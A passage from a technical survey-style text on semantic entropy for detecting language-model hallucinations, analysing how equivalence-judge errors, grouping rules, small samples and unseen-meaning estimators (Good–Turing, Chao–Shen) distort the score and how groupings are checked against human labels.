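Call the true grouping by meaning T and the program's grouping G. Their joint entropy, H(T, G), is the entropy of the finer grouping in which two answers stay together only if both T and G put them together. One can build this finer grouping by starting from T and splitting each meaning according to G, or by starting from G and splitting each group according to T. Both routes must give the same total:

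H(T, G) = H(T) + H(G|T) = H(G) + H(T|G).

H(G|T) measures false splits. It is the entropy of the way each meaning's answers spread over the program's groups, averaged over meanings in proportion to their size. H(T|G) measures false merges in the same way, by how mixed the meanings are within each of the program's groups. Rearranging gives

H(G) − H(T) = H(G|T) − H(T|G).

The error in the score therefore equals the split term minus the merge term. The sum of the two terms is called the variation of information. Meila introduced it in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information* as the information lost and gained in changing from one grouping to the other, and showed that it is a true distance between groupings. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) gives its range as 0 to the logarithm of the number of items, so the maximum for ten answers is 2.303 nats.

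Neither conditional entropy can be negative, so their difference is never larger than their sum. The entropies of two groupings therefore differ by at most the variation of information between them. They differ by exactly that much when one grouping refines the other, because the errors then either all split groups or all merge them.

The bound does not work in reverse, because a wrong grouping can still give the correct entropy. Suppose the program puts three of the six Canberra answers in one group and the other three with the three Sydney answers. The group sizes are still 6, 3 and 1, so the entropy is still 0.898 nats. But Canberra is now split across two groups, and one of those groups also contains Sydney. The split and merge terms are each 0.416, so the variation of information is 0.832. Checking the grouping therefore requires looking at which answers are together.

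### How the grouping rule amplifies errors

A judge can make two kinds of error on a pair of answers. A miss is a failure to match two answers with the same meaning, and a false match is a match between two answers with different meanings. We assume for now that errors on different pairs are independent. Error rates of 5% or 10% are not pessimistic, since *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports pairwise agreement of only 0.80 to 0.84 between a prompted language model and a human rater.

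In an example with two meanings and five answers for each, the judge always matches answers with the same meaning but has a 5% chance of wrongly matching any pair with different meanings. There are 25 such pairs, and chain merging joins the two groups if the judge wrongly matches any of them. This happens with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72, and the entropy then falls from 0.693 nats to 0. With a false-match rate of 1%, the probability is still 0.22.

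The greedy rule is much less sensitive to false matches. It compares each answer of the later meaning with the first group's representative, so a false match misplaces only that answer. At least one of the five is misplaced with probability 0.23, but the average entropy is 0.687 nats, close to the correct 0.693.

Misses raise the entropy. Suppose all ten answers have the same meaning and the judge misses 10% of pairs. The greedy rule gives the correct score of 0 only if the judge matches all nine later answers to the first, so the score is positive with probability 1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61, and it averages 0.25 nats overall. With chain merging, an answer ends up in its own cluster only if the judge misses all nine of its pairs, which almost never happens.

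| Grouping rule | One meaning, 10% misses: chance of a false split | Two meanings, 5% false matches: chance of a false merge |
|---|---|---|
| Merge everything linked by a chain | Practically 0 | 0.72 |
| Compare with the first member | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Require a match with every member | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Contradict the fewest verdicts | 0.01 | Under 0.001 |

The last column counts any group that contains both meanings, even if only one answer is misplaced. The values for the two greedy rules assume that answers arrive in random order.

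Correlation clustering, which looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest of the judge's verdicts, does best in this comparison by a wide margin. It would separate one answer from nine others with the same meaning only if the judge wrongly marked at least five of that answer's nine pairs as different. It needs all 45 pairwise comparisons for ten answers, but that is a modest amount of computation. If the judge's errors were independent, much of the error in the entropy would therefore come from the grouping rule, and a better rule would remove it.

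The algorithm in *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries* (2021) compares each new item with several members of a group and takes a majority vote, because with a single representative, one wrong judgment can misplace the item. If each judgment has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But in a sample of ten answers, the early ones have only one or two group members to compare with, which is too few for a majority vote to correct an error.

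Kaur and colleagues give an example of a grouping error made without such a vote. When asked what "The Old Lady of Threadneedle Street" is, a model mostly answered "Bank of England", and the original greedy rule put an answer with a different meaning in the same group. They attribute errors like this to matching an answer against only one member of a group. Current work still uses this single-member rule. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for instance, combines it with two-way entailment.

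Requiring entailment in both directions also increases misses. If the judge misses entailment 10% of the time in each direction, independently, it misses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of equivalent pairs. The chance that the greedy rule gives ten equivalent answers a positive entropy then rises from 0.61 to 0.85. However, a false match requires an error in both directions, so a 5% rate in each becomes 0.25% for the pair. Accepting entailment in either direction, as Kaur and colleagues do, lowers misses to 1% but raises false matches to almost 10%.

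### Semantic spectral entropy

Liu's spectral clustering method, semantic spectral entropy, assumes a specific model of the judge's errors. It treats the sampled texts as points in a random graph and links two texts when the judge returns "same". Two texts with the same meaning get a link with probability p, and two with different meanings get one with probability q. A perfect judge would have p = 1 and q = 0. Statisticians call such a graph a stochastic block model and have studied how to recover its groups.

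The method has four steps:

1. A language model judges every pair of texts, which fills a matrix E with ones and zeros.
2. The program computes L = D − E, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of matches for each text.
3. It takes K eigenvectors of L, where K is the number of groups, so that each text has K coordinates. It then runs k-means on these coordinates.
4. It counts the texts in each group and computes the entropy of the shares.

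The method works because texts with the same meaning have similar patterns of matches. Without errors, the eigenvectors can give all texts with one meaning the same coordinates. Errors scatter these coordinates, but each of the n texts is compared with the n − 1 others, so independent errors largely average out.

One lemma turns misplaced texts into an error in entropy. If n_min is the size of the smallest true group and c is a number below 1 with 2K·n_min/n ≥ c, then

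|estimated entropy − entropy of the true grouping| ≤ h*(2K/c) × M/n, where h*(x) = x + ln x.

M is the number of wrong entries in the table that assigns texts to groups, so each misplaced text counts twice. The lemma is useful for proving convergence, but its limit is loose for small samples. For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, K is 3 and c can be 0.6, so one misplaced answer gives a limit of 12.3 × 0.2 = 2.46 nats. That is more than ln 10, the largest possible entropy for ten answers, so the limit excludes no possible change. Moving one answer between the three groups changes the entropy by at most 0.287 nats.

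The split and merge terms give a tighter limit on the error in the score, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. If a share ε of the answers is misplaced among K groups, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that neither term exceeds h(ε) + ε ln(K − 1). With one answer in ten misplaced among three groups, this limit is 0.394 nats.

### What the convergence results promise

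Liu proves that, for a fixed set of n texts, the estimated entropy approaches the entropy of their true grouping as n grows, with an error of order 1/n. If the texts are drawn independently from a model, the estimate approaches the entropy of the model's distribution over meanings more slowly, with an error of order √(ln n / n). Liu explains that the rates differ because n texts give n(n − 1)/2 judgments about whether two texts belong together, but only n independent draws from the model.

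Besides a known number of groups, these results assume that every group holds at least a fixed share of the texts and that verdicts on different pairs are independent with the same p and q throughout. They also say little about samples of practical size:

- The theorem that the estimate converges almost surely relies on a condition with a constant of 10⁻⁸. Only samples of more than 10¹⁸ texts can satisfy it, so the theorem describes a limit and nothing else.
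- The proof of the 1/n rate cites a theorem that holds for some fixed constant, and then chooses the value of that constant to suit the argument. The rate still follows for large enough n, but the printed bound does not.
- The bound for texts drawn from a model is very loose. With three meanings, the rarest of which has probability 0.2, it exceeds ln 3, the maximum for three groups, until there are about 1,500 texts.

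The simulation is more informative. Liu wrote sentences listing the hobbies of an imaginary man named John, varying the order of the hobbies and the sentence pattern. Sentences with the same set of hobbies had the same meaning, so the true groups were known in advance. Each sample had 30, 50 or 70 texts, split among the groups in shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5; 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4; or 0.5 and 0.5. Six language models judged whether texts had the same meaning, and Liu averaged the error in entropy over ten runs for each combination.

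| Judge | p | q | p − q | Average error in nats, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Cohere Command R | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Phi | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

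The four better judges did well. Cohere's model missed 39% of the true matches, yet the entropy was off by at most 0.06 nats. The greedy rule could not keep the error this small, because even with GPT-3.5's p of 0.87, it would give ten equivalent answers a positive entropy 71% of the time.

The error was usually large when p − q was below about 0.4 and usually small above it. Liu notes that the theory does not predict this threshold. Under the model, a smaller gap should be enough when the sample is larger, but the two weak judges still had large errors with 70 texts.

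Llama's result is especially hard to explain by independent errors. In a sample with two groups of 35 texts, a p of 0.17 gives each text about six matches within its own group. If q were exactly 0 and the errors were independent, chain merging would recover both groups about 88% of the time, but the spectral method's average error in this case was 0.26 nats. Llama may have missed matches systematically, for example by accepting two lists only when their order was similar. A few false matches hidden by rounding, or a weakness in the spectral step, could also have contributed.

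### Too few answers for the guarantees

Semantic entropy is usually computed from far fewer texts than Liu's simulation uses. The smallest sample in the simulation has 30 texts, which make 435 pairs, and its smallest group has six members. Ten answers make 45 pairs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) samples five answers per question, which make ten pairs. Groups of one are also common in practice, but the simulation has none.

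The simulation also never includes a sample in which all the texts mean the same thing, a case that matters greatly for semantic entropy. Any fixed K above 1 would split such a sample, and a program would have little basis for estimating K from the 45 verdicts on ten answers.

Research on clustering with a "faulty oracle" shows how much of this difficulty any method would face. Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, study a judge that gives a wrong verdict on each pair with probability e, independently, and repeats the same verdict if asked again. They prove that a program needs on the order of nk/(1 − 2e)² comparisons to recover k groups, even when it can choose each comparison in the light of earlier verdicts. They also give an algorithm that recovers, with high probability, every group with at least

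C ln n/(1 − 2e)²

members, for some constant C. In their proof the constant is 96. At an error rate of 10%, a group would need 150 × ln n members, so the guarantee covers nothing at all until the sample has about 1,040 answers. Proofs of this kind use generous constants, and the algorithm may well succeed with smaller groups, but the theorem does not apply to samples of ten.

That algorithm is also slow for large samples, though it is fast enough for ten answers. Faster methods have guarantees only for larger groups. The guarantee in *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model* (2022) requires groups of order √n ln²n/(1 − 2e).

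No algorithm can recover very small groups reliably. Mazumdar and Saha give an example with three items, where the second belongs with either the first or the third, and the remaining item is alone. All other items are in other groups, so comparisons with them don't help determine which case holds. Even the best rule picks the wrong case with probability e, however large the rest of the sample is.

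This particular mistake would not affect the entropy, because both cases have a group of two and a group of one. But the same limit applies when the question is whether two answers form a pair or stand alone. Only one verdict decides that, and in a sample of ten it changes the entropy by 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 nats. If a model gives a rare answer twice, the program therefore has to accept the judge's verdict on whether the two match.

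### When errors are not independent

All these results assume that a judge's errors on different pairs are independent. *Gap-Free Clustering* (2023), which improves on the earlier faulty-oracle algorithms, states this assumption explicitly. Real judges violate it, because whatever leads a judge to err on one pair tends to lead it to err on similar pairs.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* measures these errors for several judges. One test paired the shortest and longest correct answers to a question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gives the publication date of *The Origin of Species*. An entailment classifier gave 1,000 such pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29. In another test, a language model rewrote correct answers so that only the key fact changed, for example from Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The original and rewritten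 answers contradicted each other, but a general-purpose embedding model gave them an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

Both patterns would make every grouping rule in the table above produce the wrong groups. Suppose ten answers name Darwin, five briefly and five in long sentences, and the judge fails to match any short answer with a long one, missing 25 of the 45 pairs. Every rule then produces two groups of five and an entropy of 0.693 nats instead of 0. If the judge instead missed each pair independently at the same rate, chain merging would still put all ten answers in one group about 95% of the time.

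False matches can be just as systematic. If five sentences name Darwin, five name Wallace, and the embedding model rates all ten as similar, every rule puts them in one group and the score is 0. The program can't detect the error, because these wrong verdicts fit a grouping perfectly.

Truncating answers can also cause this kind of error. In some runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits the pair of answers given to the classifier to 100 tokens. The classifier then cannot tell apart two long answers that differ only in the text that was cut.

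Correcting such errors requires a judge that makes different ones. More verdicts from the same judge do not help, and adding judges may not help either. Mazumdar and Saha report that majority voting sometimes increased the number of errors in their experiments with crowd workers. Different entailment classifiers often learn from the same collections of sentence pairs, so they may well make the same errors.

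*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* trains an embedding model to judge equivalence. Training uses answers to the same question, pulling pairs of correct answers together and pushing correct and incorrect answers apart. The model also receives the question as input. Replacing the entailment classifier with this judge, while keeping the same entropy formula, raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

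Part of this gain may come from a bias in the training rather than better recognition of meaning. The training never pulls two incorrect answers together, even when they make the same mistake, so the judge might split wrong answers more readily than right ones. That would raise the score on wrong answers and improve the AUROC. The paper addresses this objection with one example, in which two wordings of "Madrid" as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.98, slightly higher than two wordings of "Paris". A test on many repeated mistakes would be more convincing.

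### Missed alarms and false alarms

The program may pass a wrong answer as safe when false merges lower the score, or flag a right answer when false splits raise it. An error that raised every score by the same amount would not change the ranking of questions. For example, if the judge split every meaning in every sample into two equal halves, every score would rise by exactly ln 2 and the AUROC would stay the same.

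False merges lower the scores of uncertain questions towards those of questions on which the model always gives the same answer, which already score 0 and cannot fall. (False splits cannot raise a score above ln n, but scores for short factual answers are usually much nearer to 0.) Once several questions score 0, the entropy cannot rank them. *Semantic Energy* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on questions for which all the answers fell in one group, and the AUROC of semantic entropy was 50%, the same as guessing. About a quarter of the model's answers to these questions were wrong on TriviaQA, and about 44% were wrong on another question set.

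Such cases are common among wrong answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated responses with a score of 0 ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. These figures combine false merges with confident errors, so they do not show how many of the zero scores result from grouping mistakes.

Some direct evidence suggests that false merges harm the ranking more than false splits do. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* varied the similarity threshold of its trained judge and computed semantic entropy by counting. The average AUROC rose steadily from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7, the strictest value tried. Still stricter matching must eventually lower it, because every wording would end up in its own cluster. The entailment classifier, which tends to split short answers from long ones, reached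 only 0.612 with the same formula.

If a system raises an alarm whenever the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, its number of errors also depends on how often the model's answers agree. Suppose ten answers share one meaning on 900 of 1,000 questions and split five to five between two meanings on the other 100. The threshold is 0.4 nats, and the judge misses 10% of true matches and wrongly matches 5% of pairs with different meanings, with errors independent across pairs. The greedy rule raises about 203 false alarms and misses almost none of the split questions. Chain merging raises almost no false alarms but misses about 72 of the 100 split questions.

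Two hundred unnecessary checks may be acceptable in medicine but too many for a trivia app. False alarms are also easier to correct than false merges. A person who looks into a false alarm sees two groups of answers that plainly mean the same thing, but when a false merge brings the score to 0, nobody has a reason to look.

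## Estimating entropy from few samples when some meanings are unseen

Even with a perfect equivalence judge, a score from ten answers would tend to be too low, because ten answers are a small sample of what the model might say. The total error therefore has two parts. Grouping error is the difference between the entropy of the program's groups and that of the true grouping of the same answers. Sampling error is the difference between the entropy of that true grouping and that of the model's actual distribution over meanings. The two errors can partly cancel, and correcting for sampling error can make grouping error worse.

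### Why observed frequencies understate entropy

If a model gives each of two answers half the time, its true entropy is 0.693 nats. Two samples agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value.

Larger samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy of several distributions is never more than the entropy of their average. Observed frequencies equal the true probabilities on average, so their entropy is too low on average. Suppose a model names Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a true entropy of 0.898 nats. For samples of ten answers, the counting formula gives 0.785 nats on average.

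Part of this shortfall comes from unseen meanings, since 35% of such samples don't contain Melbourne. Uneven counts also lower the score. With two equally likely meanings, ten answers include both 99.8% of the time, but the average score is still 0.640 instead of 0.693.

*Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) shows that with m possible meanings and n answers, the average shortfall is at most ln(1 + (m − 1)/n) and approaches (m − 1)/(2n) as n grows. For three meanings and ten answers, the bound is 0.182 nats and the approximation is 0.1, while the shortfall in the Australian example is 0.113. The Miller–Madow correction adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the score, where k is the number of meanings in the sample. This works well when answers far outnumber possible meanings, but in the opposite case it recovers only about half a nat of a shortfall that may be much larger.

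Repeating the experiment may not reveal that the entropy estimate is far too low. Paninski shows that the estimate can vary little between samples despite this bias, so error bars based on that variation are much too narrow.

No formula removes the bias for every distribution, as Paninski's proof shows. An estimator's average value is the sum, over all possible samples, of its value for each sample times the probability of that sample. The probability of a sample is a product of the probabilities of its meanings, so the average is a polynomial in those probabilities. Entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so the average cannot equal the entropy for every distribution.

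An estimator also cannot usefully err on the high side. With m possible meanings, the entropy is at most ln m, and it equals ln m when all meanings are equally likely. An estimator that never exceeds ln m and is never too low on average must therefore average exactly ln m in that case, which it can do only by returning ln m for every sample.

### Estimating what the sample missed

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate species diversity from a small sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, applies two of the ecologists' estimators to semantic entropy and introduces a third.

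**Good–Turing coverage** estimates the total probability of unseen meanings as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once among n answers. The estimated coverage is the remainder, 1 − f₁/n. An answer's meaning is new to the other n − 1 answers exactly when it appears once in the whole sample, so f₁/n is the share of answers that would have been new if they had come last. This makes f₁/n an unbiased estimate of the unseen probability after n − 1 answers, and therefore slightly too high on average after n. If ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1, only one meaning appears once, so the estimate is 10% unseen and 90% covered.

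**The number of meanings** then comes from dividing k by the coverage, which gives

kn/(n − f₁).

For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this is 30/9, or 3.33 meanings. McCabe and colleagues describe coverage as the fraction of all meanings that appear in the sample, but the Good–Turing formula estimates the total probability of the meanings that appear. A later paper, *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), defines coverage in this second way. The two can differ greatly. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and spreads the rest over 100 rare answers, a typical sample of ten has groups of 9 and 1. The estimate is then 2.2 meanings, while the true number is 101.

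**The Chao–Shen estimator** corrects the entropy itself. It first multiplies each group's share by the coverage, to make room for unseen meanings:

qᵢ = (1 − f₁/n) × nᵢ/n.

It then divides each group's contribution by the chance that a meaning with probability qᵢ appears at all in n answers:

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ / (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ).

The contribution of a rare meaning therefore also accounts for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed. In the Australian sample, Melbourne has a qᵢ of 0.09 and a 61% chance of appearing, so its contribution rises from 0.217 to 0.355 nats. The total is 1.057 nats, compared with 0.898 from plain frequencies. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sample matches them exactly and the correction overestimates the entropy. The correction can reduce the average error but still increase the error for a particular question.

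**The hybrid** counts meanings by taking the larger of the Good–Turing count and the Laplacian eigenvalue score, which counts groups from graded similarities. It then replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with k divided by this count. If no two answers share a meaning, the Good–Turing coverage is zero and the Good–Turing count is undefined, so the hybrid uses the eigenvalue score alone.

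Oddly, that last rule gives the most varied sample possible a much lower count than a slightly less varied one. With one pair and eight singletons, the Good–Turing count is 9 × 10/2 = 45 meanings, but with ten singletons, the eigenvalue score cannot exceed 10.

At the other extreme, when all ten answers share a meaning, there are no singletons, so Chao–Shen returns 0. A model that gives an answer with a second meaning 10% of the time still produces such a sample 35% of the time. The hybrid can return slightly more than 0 because the eigenvalue score also reflects small differences between answers in the same group. If all the similarities are 0.9, it returns 0.086 nats.

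### False splits and the correction

All three estimators depend heavily on singletons, which a judge tends to produce when it misses a match. The table shows how individual mistakes affect the estimates for the Australian answers.

| Grouping | Sizes | Estimated meanings | Entropy from frequencies | Chao–Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 3.33 | 0.898 | 1.057 |
| Sydney split into 2 and 1 | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 5.00 | 1.089 | 1.423 |
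| Canberra split in half | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 4.44 | 1.314 | 1.463 |
| Sydney and Melbourne merged | 6, 4 | 2.00 | 0.673 | 0.675 |

Splitting one answer off the Sydney group creates another singleton, which doubles the estimated probability of unseen meanings from 10% to 20%, even though the error is only in how an existing answer was grouped. The split adds 0.191 nats to the plain entropy but 0.365 to the corrected entropy. Splitting the Canberra group in half creates no singleton, so the correction does not amplify that error. The merger removes the only singleton and, with it, almost all of the correction.

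The effect is just as large for a model whose answers all mean the same thing. If the judge fails to match one of ten such answers with the rest, the plain entropy rises from 0 to 0.325 nats and the Chao–Shen estimate to 0.526.

Other formulas for unseen items share this weakness. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total number of useful fragments in a prompt, including those its search missed, as k + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), where f₂ is the number of items seen twice. For the Australian answers, this formula gives 3 meanings with the correct grouping and 4.5 after the Sydney split.

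Biologists face the same problem in DNA surveys, where a reading error can look like a new species seen once. They cannot just discard all species seen once (singletons), because rare species carry nearly all the information about undetected ones, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes how Chiu and Chao instead estimate the true number of singletons from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. Ten answers are too few for this method. The correct Australian grouping has no meaning seen twice or four times, and only one seen three times.

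Entropy estimated from plain frequencies is too low, while false splits, where the judge puts answers with the same meaning in different groups, push the estimate up. These two errors may partly offset each other in ordinary semantic entropy. Correcting for unseen meanings removes the first error but enlarges the second, so whether the correction improves accuracy depends on how often the judge misses matches.

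### Ten answers against a hundred

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have a single correct answer per question, and BioASQ, a biomedical set, has up to 15. The fourth, POTATO, consists of 131 questions with many acceptable answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. They sampled ten answers per question and compared each estimate with a reference, the probability-weighted semantic entropy of 100 answers. These are some of the mean squared errors:

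| Question set and model | Frequencies | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Gemma-3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Phi-3.5 | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| POTATO, Phi-3.5 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| BioASQ, Gemma-2 | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| BioASQ, Mistral | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Compared with plain frequencies, it cut the error by about a third on HotpotQA and by more than half on BioASQ. But it badly overestimated entropy on three POTATO questions for Gemma-3, where a very rare meaning appeared within the first ten answers.

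Even 100 answers miss some meanings, so the reference is probably a little low too. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each additional ten answers add little information. If the reference is too low, their results may understate how much the corrections help with sampling error.

A more serious limitation is that the same entailment classifier and greedy rule grouped both the ten answers and the hundred used as the reference, so a systematic mistake appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a model always answers Canberra but does so in a long sentence 5% of the time, and the judge never matches long answers with short ones. The true entropy is 0, but 100 answers would be split into groups of about 95 and 5, giving a reference of 0.199 nats. An estimator that moves a ten-answer score from 0 towards 0.199 would then appear more accurate,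 although it only predicts the judge's mistakes better. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they took the groups as fixed and that false splits can bias the score upwards. They also had a person group answers to the POTATO questions, but they used those groups to compare judges, not as a reference for entropy.

Simulations avoid this problem because the true groups are known. McCabe and Huang drew ten items at a time from 72 artificial populations. When 20 to 50 labels were equally common, the root mean square error was 1.39 nats for plain frequencies, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for their own estimator, SENECA, which searches for a total probability for the unseen labels that matches what a sample of that size should miss. With ten labels or fewer, the error was 0.33 for plain frequencies, 0.26 for Chao–Shen and 0.25 for SENECA. Corrections for unseen meanings reduce the error when the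 groups are right, and they matter most when there are more meanings than answers.

### Better entropy estimates and the detection of wrong answers

A more accurate entropy need not detect errors better, because AUROC depends only on how the questions rank.

McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others, and computed a 95% interval for each rank.

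| Score | Interval for its rank |
|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvalue score | 1 to 3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 1 to 3 |
| Hybrid number of meanings | 1 to 4 |
| Predictive entropy (no grouping by meaning) | 3 to 4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4 to 5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbour entropy | 6 |
| Observed number of meanings, Good–Turing number, entropy from frequencies, Chao–Shen entropy, weighted semantic entropy | 7 to 11 each |

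McCabe and colleagues emphasise that a simple count of meanings can compete with more complex methods. But the Good–Turing count did no better than the number of groups in the sample, and Chao–Shen did no better than plain frequencies, despite its lower error. The hybrids rank higher, but they add the eigenvalue score, which ranks at or near the top by itself, so their advantage probably comes from graded similarity rather than the correction for unseen meanings. Predictive entropy also outranked ordinary semantic entropy here.

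A newer comparison by McCabe and Huang, with five models and six question sets, found that correction helped slightly. Five corrected estimators, including Chao–Shen and SENECA, all had a higher combined AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy, but their scores differed by at most about 0.00055. The James–Stein estimator, one of the five, had an error of 1.35 nats in the simulation with 20 to 50 equally common labels, nearly three times SENECA's. Large differences in the accuracy of entropy estimates therefore made almost no difference to detection. The eigenvalue score again ranked above all five.

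In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of their method, SHADE, depended on sample size. SHADE combines a refined Good–Turing estimate with a graded count of meanings. With five answers per question, its mean AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.671 for the entropy of plain frequencies. With ten answers, plain frequencies did better, at 0.705 against 0.694, although SHADE was still closer to the number of meanings in a 100-answer reference. These differences are hard to trust because the same table separately lists "discrete semantic entropy" at 0.649 for ten answers, which by the paper's definition is also the entropy of plain frequencies.

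Better estimation may be more useful for reducing the number of samples needed. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) use a Bayesian estimator, which combines the sampled answers with prior assumptions about the distribution. They also draw more samples for harder questions. They matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' method with 59% as many samples.

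## Checking the groups against human labels

Better estimation cannot fix groups that do not match meanings. The distances and verdicts used to form the groups cannot show whether the groups are right, so a person has to read the answers and decide which ones mean the same thing. Most published checks of this kind are small, and their main figures are easy to misread.

### Why internal checks are not enough

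The silhouette is a standard index for rating a grouping using only the distances between answers. For each answer, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The answer's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the index is the average over all answers. It approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart.

Suppose eight answers name the capital of Australia. Two short and two long ones say Canberra, and two short and two long ones say Sydney. The embedding model is more sensitive to length than to the city:

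| Pair of answers | Distance |
|---|---|
| Same city, same length | 0.02 |
| Different city, same length | 0.10 |
| Same city, different length | 0.40 |
| Different city, different length | 0.42 |

Grouping by length has a silhouette of 0.82, while grouping by city has one of −0.05. The wrong groups have the higher silhouette because they are more compact. The entropy is 0.693 nats for both groupings, so it doesn't reveal the error. These distances are plausible, since changing only the key fact in an answer left an average cosine similarity of 0.91 in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. Like the Davies–Bouldin index, the silhouette requires at least two groups.

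Another common internal check is stability. Researchers group several random subsamples, or group the same answers several times, and take similar results as support for the grouping. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) shows why this can mislead for methods such as k-means, which search for the grouping that minimizes an objective function. With enough data, such a method is stable if a single grouping is best and unstable if several tie for best. Ties come from symmetries in the data, which may be unrelated to the right number of groups.

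For example, suppose a model answers 1887, 1889 and 1925 equally often, and k-means has to form two groups of years. It joins 1887 with 1889 in practically every large sample, so two groups look stable although there are three meanings. If the answers are instead 1880, 1890 and 1900, joining the earlier pair gives the same error as joining the later pair, so the grouping depends on chance differences between samples. Two is the wrong number of groups in both cases, but the result is unstable only when the years are evenly spaced.

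Disagreement between repeated groupings of the same answers is more informative than agreement, because two different groupings cannot both match the human one. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a paper on prompts for multi-agent AI systems, a language model grouped the same texts five times. Agreement between the runs was 0.515 for one set of texts and 0.412 for another, on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. *AgentGrad* presents these above-chance values as a sign of recurring structure, but they also mean that one run is a poor guide to the next.

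### How much detail should count

Human labels are external evidence, but people can group the same answers in several reasonable ways. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012) that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing its intended use. Hennig similarly argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that which clusters count as true depends on the aim, so researchers should state their aim and the kind of cluster it calls for. For semantic entropy, the aim is to find out whether the model is unsure about the information the question asks for.

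Researchers have used different standards for deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, give their equivalence judge worked examples. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" count as different birthplaces, while "basketball player" and "professional basketball player" count as the same profession. Strict two-way entailment would separate both pairs. Their judge also ignores expressions of doubt, so "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" matches "Bill Clinton".

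Researchers must also decide whether to count a refusal as a meaning. Eikema and colleagues treat advice to use a search engine as different in meaning from an answer that names a footballer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, exclude refusals before they calculate confidence. If a model answers Canberra six times and declines to answer four times, the entropy is 0.673 nats when refusing counts as a meaning and 0 when refusals are excluded.

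Annotators therefore need a written rule before they start. A reasonable default is that two answers match if the person asking would use them in the same way. The rule should also settle predictable cases, such as a full date versus a year, a city versus its state, a correct answer with extra facts, a hedged answer, and a refusal. The judge's prompt should contain the same rule. Otherwise, a disagreement between the annotators and the judge may only reflect their different instructions.

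### Indices of agreement

To compare a person's grouping with the program's, most indices count pairs of answers. Among n answers there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, of four types:

- a pairs are together in both groupings.
- b pairs are together only in the program's grouping (false merges).
- c pairs are together only in the person's grouping (false splits).
- d pairs are apart in both.

The common indices are:

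- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of pairs on which the person and the program give the same verdict. Researchers compute it from the judge's raw verdicts or from the final groups. The two can differ, because the grouping rule overrides some verdicts.
- **The Rand index** is (a + d)/N, which is pairwise agreement for the final groups.
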